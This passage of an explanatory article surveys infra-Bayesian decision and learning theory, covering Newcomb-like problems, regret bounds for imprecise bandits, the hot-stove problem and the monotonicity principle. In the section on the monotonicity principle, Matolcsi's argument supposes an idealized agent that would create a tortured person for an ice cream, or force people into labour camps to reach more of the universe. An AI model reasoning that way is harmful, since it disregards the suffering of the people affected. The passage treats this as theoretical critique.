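The reward rises with *p* if 20*a* − 11 is positive, which means the accuracy is above 0.55. The agent should therefore always one-box above that accuracy and always two-box below it. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50. A perfect predictor gives a one-boxer $10 and a two-boxer $1, while a predictor that guesses at random gives a one-boxer $5 and a two-boxer $6.

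In general, the threshold is 1/2 plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With Nozick's usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000 it is 0.5005, so one-boxing is the better policy even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

The simulated agent chose the best policy at each predictor accuracy that Aryal and colleagues tested, with rewards averaged over 1,000 episodes. They report that the approach also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and in a game where two players have to coordinate.

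This agent had nothing to learn, however, because its model already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and its observations never changed its beliefs. The calculation does not involve a worst case either, since the model gives one expected reward for each policy. An ordinary Bayesian program with the same model would make the same choice if it compared policies instead of actions. The experiment shows that the program handles a reward that depends on the policy, but it does not test the claim that an infra-Bayesian agent would discover how the predictor works.

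### Is it an old decision theory in new notation?

Several readers suspected that infra-Bayesianism adds nothing to the analysis of these problems. One argued that the Nirvana trick assigns an infinite reward to the impossible cases only so that the minimum will ignore them. According to this reader, the modeller could just as well cross those cases out by hand, and the answer would contain only what the modeller had put in. The reader took the failure with the transparent boxes as evidence for this.

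A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* thought its treatment of Newcomb's problem was equivalent to evidential decision theory with zero probability for mistaken predictions. The reply conceded this for Newcomb's problem but pointed to counterfactual mugging, where an infra-Bayesian agent pays and an evidential agent refuses. Updateless decision theory also pays, and another reader asked why one should not just combine it with ordinary Bayesian beliefs.

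For a single problem that the agent fully understands, the objection is right. Whenever the construction works, Murphy does best by guessing correctly, so the agent compares the real expected losses of its policies. An updateless Bayesian makes the same comparison directly, and also gets the transparent problem right.

Later work by Appel partly answers the objection that the trick is artificial. Appel started from hypotheses that describe the world from outside, without treating the agent's action as an input, and translated them in the most obvious way into hypotheses about what follows from each policy. The state of maximum reward then appeared without having to be added separately. This makes the rule look less arbitrary, but the agent still makes the same choices as an updateless agent.

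Kosoy's main reply is that infra-Bayesianism has a different purpose from causal and evidential decision theory. Those theories assume that the agent already has the model of the world they require, whereas infra-Bayesianism concerns whether an agent will learn to act well after meeting a predictor many times. Classical reinforcement learning does not guarantee this for Newcomb-like games in general, although it succeeds on the original problem with a perfect predictor. For an infra-Bayesian agent, one-boxing, refusing the blackmailer and paying the mugger all follow from low regret on a law, the same requirement that made it learn the infra-bandits, without a separate principle about predictors.

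The reply shows that infra-Bayesian learning covers these problems, but it does not show that Bayesian learning cannot cover them. The proof that Bayes-optimal policies learn a learnable class does not assume that an environment responds only to actions. A Bayesian agent could therefore include Newcombian problems among its hypotheses, choose one policy for the whole future, and learn them too. It could even learn to one-box with transparent boxes by trying that policy for some episodes and finding the box full.

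Such an agent needs a hypothesis that correctly describes how the predictor responds to every policy, which is the realizability assumption again. A law can leave part of the predictor's behaviour to Murphy, as Ingrid did with Omega's bets. As in the earlier cases, the infra-Bayesian approach therefore has an advantage in Newcomb-like problems only when the agent cannot describe the problem completely.

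Combining updateless choice with learning also causes problems. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a counterfactual mugging in which Omega flips a coin once, then returns every week to ask for another $100 because of that same flip. An updateless agent keeps paying forever to benefit a world in which the coin landed the other way. After a hundred weeks, this may seem more like a failure to learn how the coin landed than a wise policy.

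An infra-Bayesian agent's behavior here depends on its hypotheses. If one law contains the fair flip, the agent treats both outcomes as parts of one plan and keeps paying. If it instead has a separate law for each outcome, it must stop paying to have low regret under the law in which Omega always asks for money. The other law gives it no reason to continue, because Omega never asks under that law, so Murphy can guess that the agent would refuse and nothing will contradict the guess. The agent is updateless about chances inside a law but learns which law is true, so the designer has to decide which uncertainties to put inside a law and which to represent as separate laws.

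For now, the learning guarantee is a standard that an agent should meet, but there is no practical method for meeting it. Kosoy noted that one could treat every policy as a lever on a slot machine and apply a standard adversarial bandit algorithm, but this would be blind trial and error that doesn't exploit any regularities in the world. Counterfactual mugging needs the more general laws with vanishing probability. At the time of that exchange, nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for these laws, although Kosoy thought it very likely that one exists.

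## Slot machines whose odds are only partly fixed

Most of the guarantees so far are that regret eventually becomes small, with no limit on how long that takes. Theorists know most about how fast regret shrinks in the *multi-armed bandit*, a slot machine with several levers, or arms. They usually add up regret over a fixed number of pulls, N, without discounting. If the total grows like √N, it is about 100 after 10,000 pulls and 1,000 after a million, so the regret per pull falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

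### Three kinds of slot machine

Suppose a machine has two levers, each pull pays 1 or 0, and the agent makes 10,000 pulls. Lever 1 pays out half of the time. The agent doesn't know this, and what it can expect of lever 2 depends on the kind of bandit:

- In a *stochastic* bandit, every lever has fixed odds. Low regret means that the agent earns nearly as much as someone who knew the odds from the start.
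- In an *adversarial* bandit, the operator of the machine can change the odds before every pull. Low regret means that the agent earns nearly as much as the best single lever would have earned on the same turns.
- An *imprecise* bandit is an infra-bandit, so every lever has a credal set, and the operator takes Murphy's role. Low regret means that the agent earns at least nearly as much as the best guarantee that any lever offers.

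In one example of the imprecise case, lever 2's chance of paying can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. If the operator sets it at 0.9 for the first 5,000 pulls and 0.4 for the next 5,000, the average is 0.65.

| Setting | Lever 2's chance of paying | Benchmark | Regret of always pulling lever 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | always 0.65 | 6,500 (best odds) | 1,500 |
| Adversarial | 0.9, then 0.4 | 6,500 (best lever in hindsight) | 1,500 |
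| Imprecise | 0.9, then 0.4 | 5,000 (best guarantee) | 0 |

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis, analyses the third setting and acknowledges that its notion of regret is weaker than the adversarial one. An agent can have low regret by this weaker definition and still miss the good odds on lever 2.

The usual method for stochastic bandits is *UCB* (upper confidence bound). It scores each lever by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent pulls that lever more often, and always pulls the lever with the highest score. That lever is either good or overrated, and if it is overrated, further pulls lower its score. An opponent could predict these choices, so *Exp3*, a standard method for adversarial bandits, picks levers at random, favouring those it estimates would have earned more so far. With K levers, the best possible regret is of order √(KN)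 in both settings.

Exp3 also handles imprecise bandits with few levers. Lever 1 would have earned about 5,000 whatever the operator did, so the best lever in hindsight would have earned at least that much. An agent that earns nearly as much as the best lever therefore also meets the lower benchmark.

### An operator who reacts

As in the earlier example of the red and green light, comparing actions in hindsight works badly when the operator reacts to the agent. Suppose lever 2 pays with probability 0.9 if the agent's previous pull was also lever 2, and 0.4 if it was lever 1. Always pulling lever 2 would earn about 0.9 per pull. Suppose the agent instead picks lever 2 with probability 0.1 on each of its 10,000 turns. Lever 2's average chance of paying is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45, so lever 1 looks better in hindsight. The agent earns 0.495 per pull and has an adversarial regret of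 only about 50, although it could have earned nearly twice as much.

Kosoy calls low adversarial regret a modest goal, since it ignores how a different choice would have changed later turns.

The imprecise benchmark of 5,000 doesn't account for the missed opportunity either, because a bandit's credal sets don't depend on earlier pulls. However, a law that records the last lever pulled can assign lever 2 a 0.9 probability of paying when the agent repeats it. The best guarantee under that law is close to 0.9 per pull, so an agent with low regret under the law has to discover the pattern.

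Repairing the adversarial benchmark in a similar way, by comparing the agent with the best whole policy in hindsight, would set too high a standard. Appel and Kosoy point to a theorem by Yi Tian and colleagues about a family of games in which regret against this benchmark must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The worst-case benchmark avoids the problem because it doesn't require the agent to exploit everything that a particular opponent happened to do.

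### Too many levers to try

A regret of order √(KN) is no help if there are infinitely many levers. The agent then has to learn about some levers by pulling others, which requires an assumption about how the levers are related. In a *linear* stochastic bandit, each lever has known features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. In the adversarial version, the weights can change every turn, but the reward must still be linear in the features.

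Kosoy gives an example that fits neither version. A city sets its traffic lights every day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Residents make a fixed expected number of leisure trips, but their choice between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A slightly longer red light could make many of them switch destinations at once, so the reward need not vary smoothly with the settings.

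Suppose there are 600 leisure trips and 300 trips on the crossing road. At a light with r seconds of red and g seconds of green, a driver waits r²/(2(r + g)) seconds on average, which is the chance of meeting red times half the length of the red. One plan gives beach traffic 20 seconds of red and 40 of green, and cinema traffic the reverse. Another gives everyone 30 seconds of red and 30 of green.

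| Plan | Total wait if everyone goes to the beach | Total wait if everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the beach road | 7,000 seconds | 13,000 seconds |
| Equal times | 9,000 seconds | 9,000 seconds |

The plan with equal times has the better guarantee of the two. To calculate that guarantee, the city needs the two totals, 600 and 300, which it can learn from daily counts. It doesn't need to predict how the leisure trips will divide.

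In Kosoy's linear version of the imprecise bandit, each hypothesis consists of equations that the expected outcome must satisfy, such as "beach trips and cinema trips add up to 600". The equations can differ from lever to lever, but they depend linearly on a limited number of unknown quantities. After each pull, the agent sees its reward and the whole outcome, which in this example is the traffic on each road.

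### How the agent narrows down its hypotheses

Kosoy's algorithm, *IUCB* (imprecise UCB), applies the optimism of UCB to whole hypotheses:

1. Start with the set of all hypotheses in the class.
2. Find the hypothesis in the set that promises the highest guaranteed reward, and choose the lever that achieves it.
3. Pull that lever repeatedly and keep the average of the outcomes. Stop when some remaining hypothesis disagrees with the average by much more than chance could explain.
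4. Discard every hypothesis that doesn't fit the average to within the margin for chance, and go back to step 2.

The agent pulls the same lever many times and averages the outcomes. The operator may use a different distribution on each pull, but all of these distributions belong to the same convex set, so their average does too. The random error in the average outcome shrinks like one over the square root of the number of pulls.

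As long as the average fits every remaining hypothesis, including the optimistic one, the agent has been earning at least roughly what the optimistic hypothesis guarantees. With high probability, the true hypothesis is still in the set, so its guarantee is no higher than the optimistic one's, and the agent has little regret during this time. When the average stops fitting, the agent can cut the set down sharply in at least one direction. If the hypotheses have d unknown quantities, this can happen only about d² times, up to logarithmic factors, before the set is too thin for further errors to matter.

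In the traffic example, the city might start from the optimistic hypothesis of 400 leisure trips and 100 crossing trips, which the counts soon refute. If the residents then all go to the beach for a year, the city learns nothing about what would make them prefer the cinema, but its guarantee doesn't depend on knowing this.

### What the speed depends on

For hypotheses with d unknown quantities and m independent equations, Kosoy proved that the expected regret of IUCB grows at most like

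(R/S) × d² × m^(5/6) × √N,

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that barely grows with N. The numbers R and S have no counterpart in the classical theory.

S measures the angle at which the equations cut the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the expected outcome can be any point in a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis restricts it to a straight line. A linear reward is then lowest at one end of the segment of the line inside the disc. If the line passes through the centre, S is 1, and a small error in the line's position hardly changes where the segment ends. If the line passes 0.995 from the centre, S is about 0.1, and moving the line by 0.001 moves each end by about 0.01. When S is small, the agent therefore needs much more precise estimates to know what reward a lever guarantees.

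Many natural hypotheses avoid this problem. S is 1 if the hypothesis fixes the probability of one event given another, and at least 1/k if it fixes the probabilities of k logically independent events.

R is large when levers differ greatly in how much they reveal about the hypothesis. Kosoy constructed a case in which nearly all levers give almost the same observations whichever hypothesis is true, and only a narrow band of levers reveals which one is true and pays well. If R is about N^1.5 (a million for N = 10,000 pulls), the regret can be proportional to N, which means the agent has learned nothing useful.

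A different construction shows that S is also unavoidable. Each hypothesis in it in effect prevents the outcome from going more than halfway in some unknown direction. The opponent answers each pull with the worst outcome that the hypothesis allows, and each answer rules out only a limited range of directions. With 21 dimensions, the regret must grow at least as fast as N^0.9. The halfway limit is an inequality, which Kosoy obtained by letting S tend to zero in a family of equations. Equations are therefore much easier to learn than inequalities when there are many dimensions. The range for lever 2 in the opening example was also an inequality, but Exp3 still works there because there are only two levers.

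The regret of IUCB grows only like log N, much more slowly than √N, if every mistaken hypothesis that would lead the agent to a worse lever also makes predictions for that lever that differ from the truth by at least some minimum *gap*. This condition holds in some repeated games in which the agent doesn't know the payoffs, where Exp3 guarantees only √N. However, the logarithm is multiplied by a large factor, about 2,600 divided by the gap in a game with two moves for each player, so the advantage appears only over very many rounds.

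The thesis lists several limits. The bounds are for expected regret, so they don't exclude occasional bad runs, and the agent has to know N in advance to choose its margin for chance. For ordinary linear bandits, IUCB's bound grows like d², compared with d for classical methods. Kosoy ignored computation time, and step 2 of the algorithm can require searching through infinitely many hypotheses and levers. Kosoy's post about the thesis, *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits*, adds that nobody has extended the results from credal sets to the more general infradistributions that problems like counterfactual mugging require.

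### Earning or learning

Appel and Kosoy removed the extra factor of d with a more general method based on the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary models in 2021. This coefficient measures how much an agent may be forced to lose while it learns nothing.

The coefficient depends on a forecast for every lever and a small tolerance. When the agent chooses how often to pull each lever, some models will be so close to the forecast on those pulls that it can't tell them apart within the tolerance. The coefficient is the largest regret among these models when the agent divides its pulls to make that regret as small as possible. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always act so that it either earns nearly as much as possible or finds out that its forecast is wrong.

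For example, the forecast gives lever 1 a 0.5 chance of paying and lever 2 a 0.4 chance, while a rival model agrees about lever 1 but gives lever 2 a 0.9 chance. If the agent pulls only lever 1, it can't distinguish the two models, and its regret is 0.4 per pull if the rival is right. Foster and colleagues measured the difference between distributions with the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The two models' distributions for lever 2 differ by 0.155. Pulling that lever one time in a hundred makes the average difference 0.00155, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.001, so the rival is excluded from the comparison.

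Appel and Kosoy adapted the coefficient to models that give each lever a credal set:

- A forecast agrees with a model if it lies inside the model's set. A forecast of 0.6 for lever 2 is at distance zero from the range 0.4 to 0.9.
- The regret compares the model's best guarantee with what the agent expects to earn according to the forecast, because the opponent need not produce the model's worst case.
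- Models slightly beyond the tolerance still count, but with less weight. A model at twice the permitted squared distance counts half. Without this change, Appel and Kosoy could prove no guarantee for models far from the forecast.

The forecasts come from an imaginary betting market in which no gambler can profit forever, like the one in Kosoy's 2017 theorem. This market has a gambler for each model and also a pessimist, who profits if the forecast reward is higher than the reward the agent receives.

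The classical version has no counterpart to the pessimist. Suppose a lever guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and in fact always pays 0.8, while the forecast stays at 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the true model, since 0.9 is at least 0.7, but the agent may keep pulling the lever for a reward of 0.9 that it never receives.

If the coefficient falls in proportion to the square root of the tolerance, this method gives a regret of order √N. Appel and Kosoy also proved that if the coefficient falls more slowly than every power of the tolerance, no agent can keep its regret below N^p for any fixed p smaller than 1. Between these cases their upper and lower bounds leave gaps. For linear imprecise bandits with finitely many outcomes, the method improves on Kosoy's bound, as these powers show:

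| Quantity in the bound | Power in Kosoy's bound | Power in Appel and Kosoy's bound | Smallest power that could be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of unknown quantities | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/S | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Number of equations | 5/6 (1/2 with finitely many outcomes) | 1/2 | unknown |

The last column comes from Kosoy's lower bounds. The examples for R and S have continuous outcomes, so smaller powers might be possible when there are finitely many outcomes.

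*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives a related result for pure prediction. A forecaster may name several possible labels. It is right if one of them is correct and the true hypothesis, which may also allow several labels, rules out none of them. For any class of hypotheses, the smallest number of mistakes that a forecaster can guarantee over N rounds is constant or grows as √N or N, up to logarithmic factors.

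### Adding states

In most problems, an action also affects the situations that follow. A *robust Markov decision process* is like an infra-POMDP, except that the agent can see the states. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, worked out in 2005 how to plan in these processes by reasoning backwards from the end and assuming the worst probabilities at each step.

The tiger law is an example. If the conservation group does nothing for two years, the population's chance of surviving is at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the group pays for patrols in both years, the chance is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88. This calculation requires no learning because the group already knows the range from 8 to 20 percent. An infra-Bayesian agent has the harder task of learning the range while it acts.

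Appel and Kosoy note that most research on learning in robust processes avoids this task, typically by assuming that the agent trains in a simulator and that the real probabilities lie within some distance of the simulated ones. This approach suits a robot with a good simulator, but it assumes realizability for the simulator. Appel and Kosoy want guarantees for an agent that learns directly in the real world.

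Tian and colleagues had already obtained such a guarantee in 2020. They studied an agent that plays an unknown game in episodes against an opponent whose moves it can't see, and compared its winnings with the most it could guarantee if it knew the game. The opponent acts as Murphy, since its hidden moves determine which of the possible transitions occurs. Kosoy therefore counts the result as a regret bound for infra-Bayesian agents, although Tian and colleagues did not present it as one.

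With s states, a actions, H steps per episode and N episodes, Tian and colleagues proved a regret bound of order H² × (sa)^(1/3) × N^(2/3). Scaling rewards so that an episode guarantees at most 1 removes one factor of H. With that scaling, Appel and Kosoy obtained H × √(s³aN), which grows more slowly with N but faster with the number of states. If one ignores constants and logarithms, the newer bound is smaller only when N exceeds s⁷a, which is 6.4 billion episodes for 20 states and 5 actions.

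Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient. When their paper appeared, it was not known whether any polynomial-time algorithm could achieve √N regret in these processes.

### When the computation is feasible

After the thesis, Kosoy suspected that linear imprecise bandits lacked an efficient algorithm mainly because nobody had tried hard enough to find one. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) confirmed this for one special case. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √N, up to logarithmic factors, for bandits in which the levers and the outcomes each fill a ball and both the equations and the reward are linear. That rate is the best possible, because this class includes ordinary linear bandits.

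IUCB shrinks a set of hypotheses, whereas the new algorithm expands an ellipsoid that covers the combinations of levers and average outcomes observed so far. The agent scores each lever by its worst outcome, but adds a penalty term that makes outcomes unlike those in the ellipsoid count as less bad. The score is optimistic because the opponent may have bad outcomes it hasn't used yet. The agent pulls the lever with the highest score until the average outcome is too far from the ellipsoid, and then enlarges the ellipsoid, which happens only about log N times.

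The difficult step is finding the lever with the highest score, because each score is itself a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak rewrote the problem as a single maximisation with a small, fixed number of quadratic constraints, which an existing method could solve in polynomial time. Their first version had a regret of order N^(2/3). They report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved this to √N.

Small changes to the special case make the problem NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for these variants unless P = NP. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape when each pull has finitely many possible outcomes. Another lets the levers form a general polytope. In both cases, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis couldn't in general find the best lever efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which an agent that knows the hypothesis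 can easily find the best lever, but learning the hypothesis well enough to act on it is computationally hard.

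## The hot stove: an agent that expects the worst

All of these guarantees depend on the agent planning around Murphy, an imagined enemy, and some readers have doubted from the start that it should. Some expect such an agent to be too timid, while others expect it to behave strangely once it has learned that the world is better than the worst case.

### Planning for a stroke

A reader of the 2020 posts asked for a better defence of worst-case reasoning. In the worst case, the reader might have a stroke in the next few seconds and die, but nobody chooses plans by how well they would work in that case.

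Kosoy answered that the agent assumes the worst case only within each law, and has a prior over many laws. One of these laws can cap the chance of a stroke, and the agent will learn that law and plan accordingly. Much of this learning is easy. For example, if the chair in the room stays intact, some law must be keeping Murphy from breaking it. The agent therefore assumes the worst only about what it does not know and cannot learn.

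Another reader imagined an agent playing a slot machine while a meteor might come through the ceiling. Suppose an afternoon of play is worth 0.6 without a meteor and 0 with one, while an afternoon saying goodbye to family is worth 0.2 either way. If one law allows both possibilities, the worst-case values are 0 for playing and 0.2 for saying goodbye, so the agent says goodbye. Appel granted that the theory recommends this under complete Knightian uncertainty about the meteor.

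The result changes if the agent gives a probability of 0.95 to a law that excludes the meteor and 0.05 to a law that allows it. Playing is then worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the agent plays. It might still make a quick phone call first. If the call lowers the payoff by 0.001 without a meteor and adds 0.1 with one, it raises the total to about 0.574. If the agent's actions made no difference under the second law, that law would have no effect on the agent's choice, like the earlier hypothesis of a completely unknown urn.

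A third reader suspected that best-case reasoning would work just as well with suitable changes elsewhere. Kosoy replied that, unlike worst-case reasoning, best-case reasoning would not guarantee the agent a minimum reward under a true law. Kosoy also mentioned an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, one can express almost any guarantee as a worst-case value under some law.

The guarantee can require the agent to pass up bets that look favorable. Suppose someone chooses the odd-numbered bits of a sequence and seems slightly more likely to choose 1 than 0. A cautious gambler would bet a little on 1, but an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about those bits would never bet on them.

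### Good luck that no law explains

Matolcsi describes a harder case in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. An agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It is raining and the agent has stubbed its toe, which is what it expects from Murphy. When the rain stops, the agent takes this for a trick to make it touch the stove, and keeps away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than an unburned hand, so Murphy would gain nothing by using them as a trick. The agent has no plan for such a day, so it might as well touch the stove.

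A numerical example shows why low regret allows this. Suppose a burn adds 1 to the agent's loss, and the other events of a day add between 0 and 10 in total. The agent's only law fixes the loss from touching the stove at 1 and doesn't constrain anything else. Murphy can make the agent lose 10 a day whatever it does, so no policy guarantees a smaller loss. Consider an agent that avoids the stove on the first day, and afterwards touches it whenever the loss from other events has averaged 9 or less per day so far.

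This policy has no regret at all under the law. Suppose the agent touches the stove on day *t*. Other events have cost at most 9(*t* − 1) before that day and cost at most 10 on the day itself, and the agent has burned its hand at most *t* − 1 times. Its total loss is therefore at most

9(*t* − 1) + 10 + (*t* − 1) = 10*t*.

On all other days it loses at most 10, so its average loss since the first day never exceeds 10. The discounted loss is a weighted average of these running averages, so it never exceeds 10 either. But in a world where other events cause a loss of 5 a day, the agent burns its hand every day from the second day on and loses 6 a day instead of 5.

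This is the same failure as on the square-free numbers, since Murphy would have to give up at least as much as the agent would lose from the mistake to trigger it. More burns would not help, because the agent already knows exactly what the stove does but lacks a law that accounts for its good luck.

### Caps on the average loss

The best repair Matolcsi had heard of is to include in the class, for many values of *c*, a law under which the stove always burns and all other events cause an average loss of at most *c* per turn. In the example, the law with a cap of 5 rules out the bad policy, because Murphy could make other events cause a loss of exactly 5 every day. The agent would then lose 6 a day under that policy, while staying away from the stove would guarantee an average loss of no more than 5.

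The caps have to be close together for low regret to keep the agent from touching the stove often. If other events really cause a loss of 4.35 a day and the class contains only whole-number caps, an agent with low regret under the cap of 5 can still touch the stove on up to 65 percent of days. With caps 0.1 apart, that limit falls to 5 percent.

Matolcsi objects that an average needs a time frame. A fixed window, such as "any 100 days in a row cost at most 500", fails if good and bad days come in ever longer runs, like the coin flips that defeated Laplace's rule. For example, one day with a loss of 0 might be followed by two with a loss of 10, four with 0, eight with 10, and so on. The fourth bad run lasts 128 days, which refutes every cap below 10 per day for the 100-day window. Later runs do the same for longer windows. Eventually only the law that rules nothing out remains, and because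 the running average cost of other events never exceeds about 6.67 per day, the agent goes back to touching the stove every day.

The other option is to cap the discounted loss over the agent's whole life. Such a law would have to depend on the discount factor γ, but learnability requires the regret under each fixed law to approach zero as γ approaches 1. Matolcsi illustrates the danger with a law under which the stove burns the agent for a certain part of its life and then turns things to gold.

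An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9999 has an effective lifespan of about 1/(1 − γ) = 10,000 turns. If the gold comes after 5,000 touches, testing for it uses turns that carry about 39 percent of the total discounted weight. With the threshold fixed at 5,000, that share drops to 0.5 percent when γ is 0.999999. But if the threshold is always half the lifespan, the share stays at about 39 percent however patient the agent is. Testing then loses heavily if the stove only ever burns, while not testing may miss a fortune, so no policy does well in both cases, as in the Heaven-or-Hell problem. A law that caps lifetime loss doesn't guarantee any gold, but if the definition of laws allows the cap to depend on γ, it also allows the threshold for the gold to depend on γ.

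Matolcsi saw no third option. One candidate, a cap on the running average since the first day, limits the discounted loss without using γ. However, it would let Murphy offset later bad days with earlier good ones, and no finite number of states can track a surplus of good days that may grow forever. Kosoy's learnability theorem covers only finite-state laws, so it would not apply. The cap would also be too loose for the doubling runs, because it would have to be at least 6.67, while a patient agent's discounted loss from those runs is only about 5. That difference leaves room for a burn every day.

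### A mistake or an experiment?

Kosoy thought the story misrepresented the agent, which touches the stove to test hypotheses under which touching it is sometimes good. She argued that every learner has to explore, and that the stove example was chosen to make exploring look foolish. People who played with chemicals may have looked foolish too, but their experiments led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi replied that this agent has already burned its hand many times, and he found it odd that a change in the weather could cancel a guarantee about the stove.

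Kosoy agreed that low regret doesn't rule out the behaviour, but expected natural algorithms to avoid it. An algorithm like UCB would touch the stove only if doing so was part of the best policy under some plausible law. But a law can have several best policies, and the stove-touching policy above is one of them. Kosoy therefore suggested looking for *robustly optimal* policies, which are limits of the policies that are best when the law includes a little random noise. With noise, good days sometimes happen by chance, and a burn on such a day is simply a loss.

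Kosoy first proposed that a learner should converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true law, but soon withdrew the proposal. Several laws can be true of the same world, some more detailed than others, and they may not share a robustly optimal policy. In Kosoy's example, observation *p* has a loss of 0 and *q* a loss of 1, while action *a* has a loss of 0 and *b* a loss of 0.1. Under the law that allows everything, the only robustly optimal policy is always to play *a*. But playing *b* after seeing *p* is robustly optimal under some more detailed laws, because *b* might make *p* more likely.

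A law under which actions never affect observations would exclude this possibility. Murphy would then have to act without seeing everything the agent does. Kosoy suspected that the agent might need randomness hidden from Murphy, which could spoil the treatment of Newcomb-like problems.

Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior never finishes learning that the stove always burns. Touching it might always help in some possible way, so the agent has to keep checking. This is a good reason to touch the stove occasionally, but an agent can also burn its hand every day and still have low regret.

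### An agent that cannot disvalue anything

Worst-case reasoning causes a different problem when the agent cares about things it can't observe. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses describe which programs the universe runs, and the agent's losses depend only on those programs and their outputs. If a person's suffering is a computation, the agent can care about it without seeing the person.

On AXRP, Kosoy called the *monotonicity principle* the weirdest and most controversial part of this theory. Under this principle, the agent can only be happier when more programs run, so it can't prefer that a program not run, even if that program is a person who wishes not to exist.

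The principle holds because the theory allows that any description of the universe might be a coarse summary of something finer, and the finer level might run additional programs. The agent can therefore become certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't. In the worst case, a bad program runs whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by trying to prevent it.

In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023), Matolcsi argues that the problem extends beyond physicalism. He adds one moral assumption, that the badness of torturing *n* perfect copies of a person in exactly the same way grows more slowly than *n*. For example, if a computer simulating the torture performs every step twice to catch errors, this does not seem twice as bad as performing each step once.

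Now someone offers to give a child an ice cream if the agent creates a new person and tortures them for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks, so it assumes that vast numbers of copies of this torture already exist there. If there are 10³⁰ copies and badness is proportional to the square root of their number, one more adds only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ times the badness of the first. Ice creams are good, so the agent assumes there are no hidden copies of this one. It accepts the deal, and in general "acts as if no event had negative value".

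Matolcsi concedes that very large universes are a problem for every theory that adds up value. But other reasoners have no reason to expect more hidden tortures than hidden ice creams, so they can still refuse. Dropping the moral assumption would also avoid the conclusion, though physicalism depends on a strong form of it, under which the number of copies doesn't matter at all. The agents in the earlier cases don't have this problem because their losses depend only on their own actions and observations.

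Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be running somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent refines its picture of the world. Kosoy conjectured that this matters for learning but did not know whether it was necessary. Kosoy stressed that nobody was proposing to build a powerful AI on these assumptions yet.

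Another defence is that the reachable universe is probably finite, so an agent that creates suffering gives up the chance to create happiness in the same place. Matolcsi was not reassured, since such an agent might still force everyone on Earth into labour camps if this let its probes reach slightly more of the universe. It might also create torture chambers so that people could feel the joy of rescuing others from them.

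A reader of Matolcsi's post objected that expecting the worst is a mistake in situations that are already worse than chance would make them. The reader granted that it is usually sensible to expect the worst from unknown effects, because random changes to a city or a human body nearly always do harm. But someone who deliberately picks wrong answers on a five-option test would do better by guessing, which gets about 20 percent right, and meteor impacts would make a minefield safer. In a world arranged to cause as much suffering as possible, random sabotage would probably help, but an agent that expects the worst from it would see no reason to try. The reader suggested a Murphy who pushes outcomes towards what chance would produce, but didn't know how this would affect the theory's proofs.

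### Taking the principle out of physicalism

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), by Marcus Ogren, removes the principle by changing how the agent infers which programs are running. The universe is running a program if the physical universe would look different were the program's output different. The original version of this inference, the *bridge transform*, keeps every conclusion compatible with the agent's beliefs about physics, which always includes the conclusion that every program is running.

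Ogren's "conservative" bridge transform starts from the conclusions in which only the programs required by the agent's beliefs about physics run. The agent can therefore count a program as bad and expect to prevent it from running. Ogren proves that the new transform still produces valid hypotheses and can produce all of them, including those that the monotonicity principle had excluded.

Kosoy outlined the same change but thinks the principle still captures something true about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't, which limits the guarantees anyone can prove. Matolcsi's argument also still partly holds, because if the agent's hypothesis leaves the physical contents of some unobserved region open, Murphy can fill that region with suffering.

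### Would a capable agent reason this way?

Matolcsi had asked for a version without the principle in *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, which he published in February 2023 after studying the theory for three months. He called physicalism a failed framework because of the principle. He was less critical of the rest of the theory, which he thought handled predictors well and improved on classical learning theory outside the hypothesis class, though he couldn't say by how much. But he found few concrete results that distinguished infra-Bayesian agents from earlier ideal agents, and he advised newcomers to try the problems themselves before studying Kosoy's solutions.

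Matolcsi also doubted that real AI systems would come close to any such ideal. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind in the face of evidence, but knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents would hardly have helped British generals predict what he would do. Matolcsi expected the first very powerful AI systems to run on a similar jumble of rules of thumb. Kosoy guessed instead that sufficiently intelligent agents would be approximately infra-Bayesian, so the theory would help people understand them. Ogren speculates that AI systems may eventually behave like physicalist agents.

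Another reader thought that training would favour plain Bayesian agents, since most situations contain no adversary, and without one, caution only reduces reward. According to Matolcsi, Kosoy would answer that plain Bayesianism is not available, because an agent's hypotheses normally leave out the truth.

Kosoy made a related point about Solomonoff induction, which people often justify by saying that the universe is simple. A version that a real agent could run would be justified only if the universe were also easy to compute, which it isn't. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only the weaker assumption that the universe has some simple properties that are easy to compute and useful to know.

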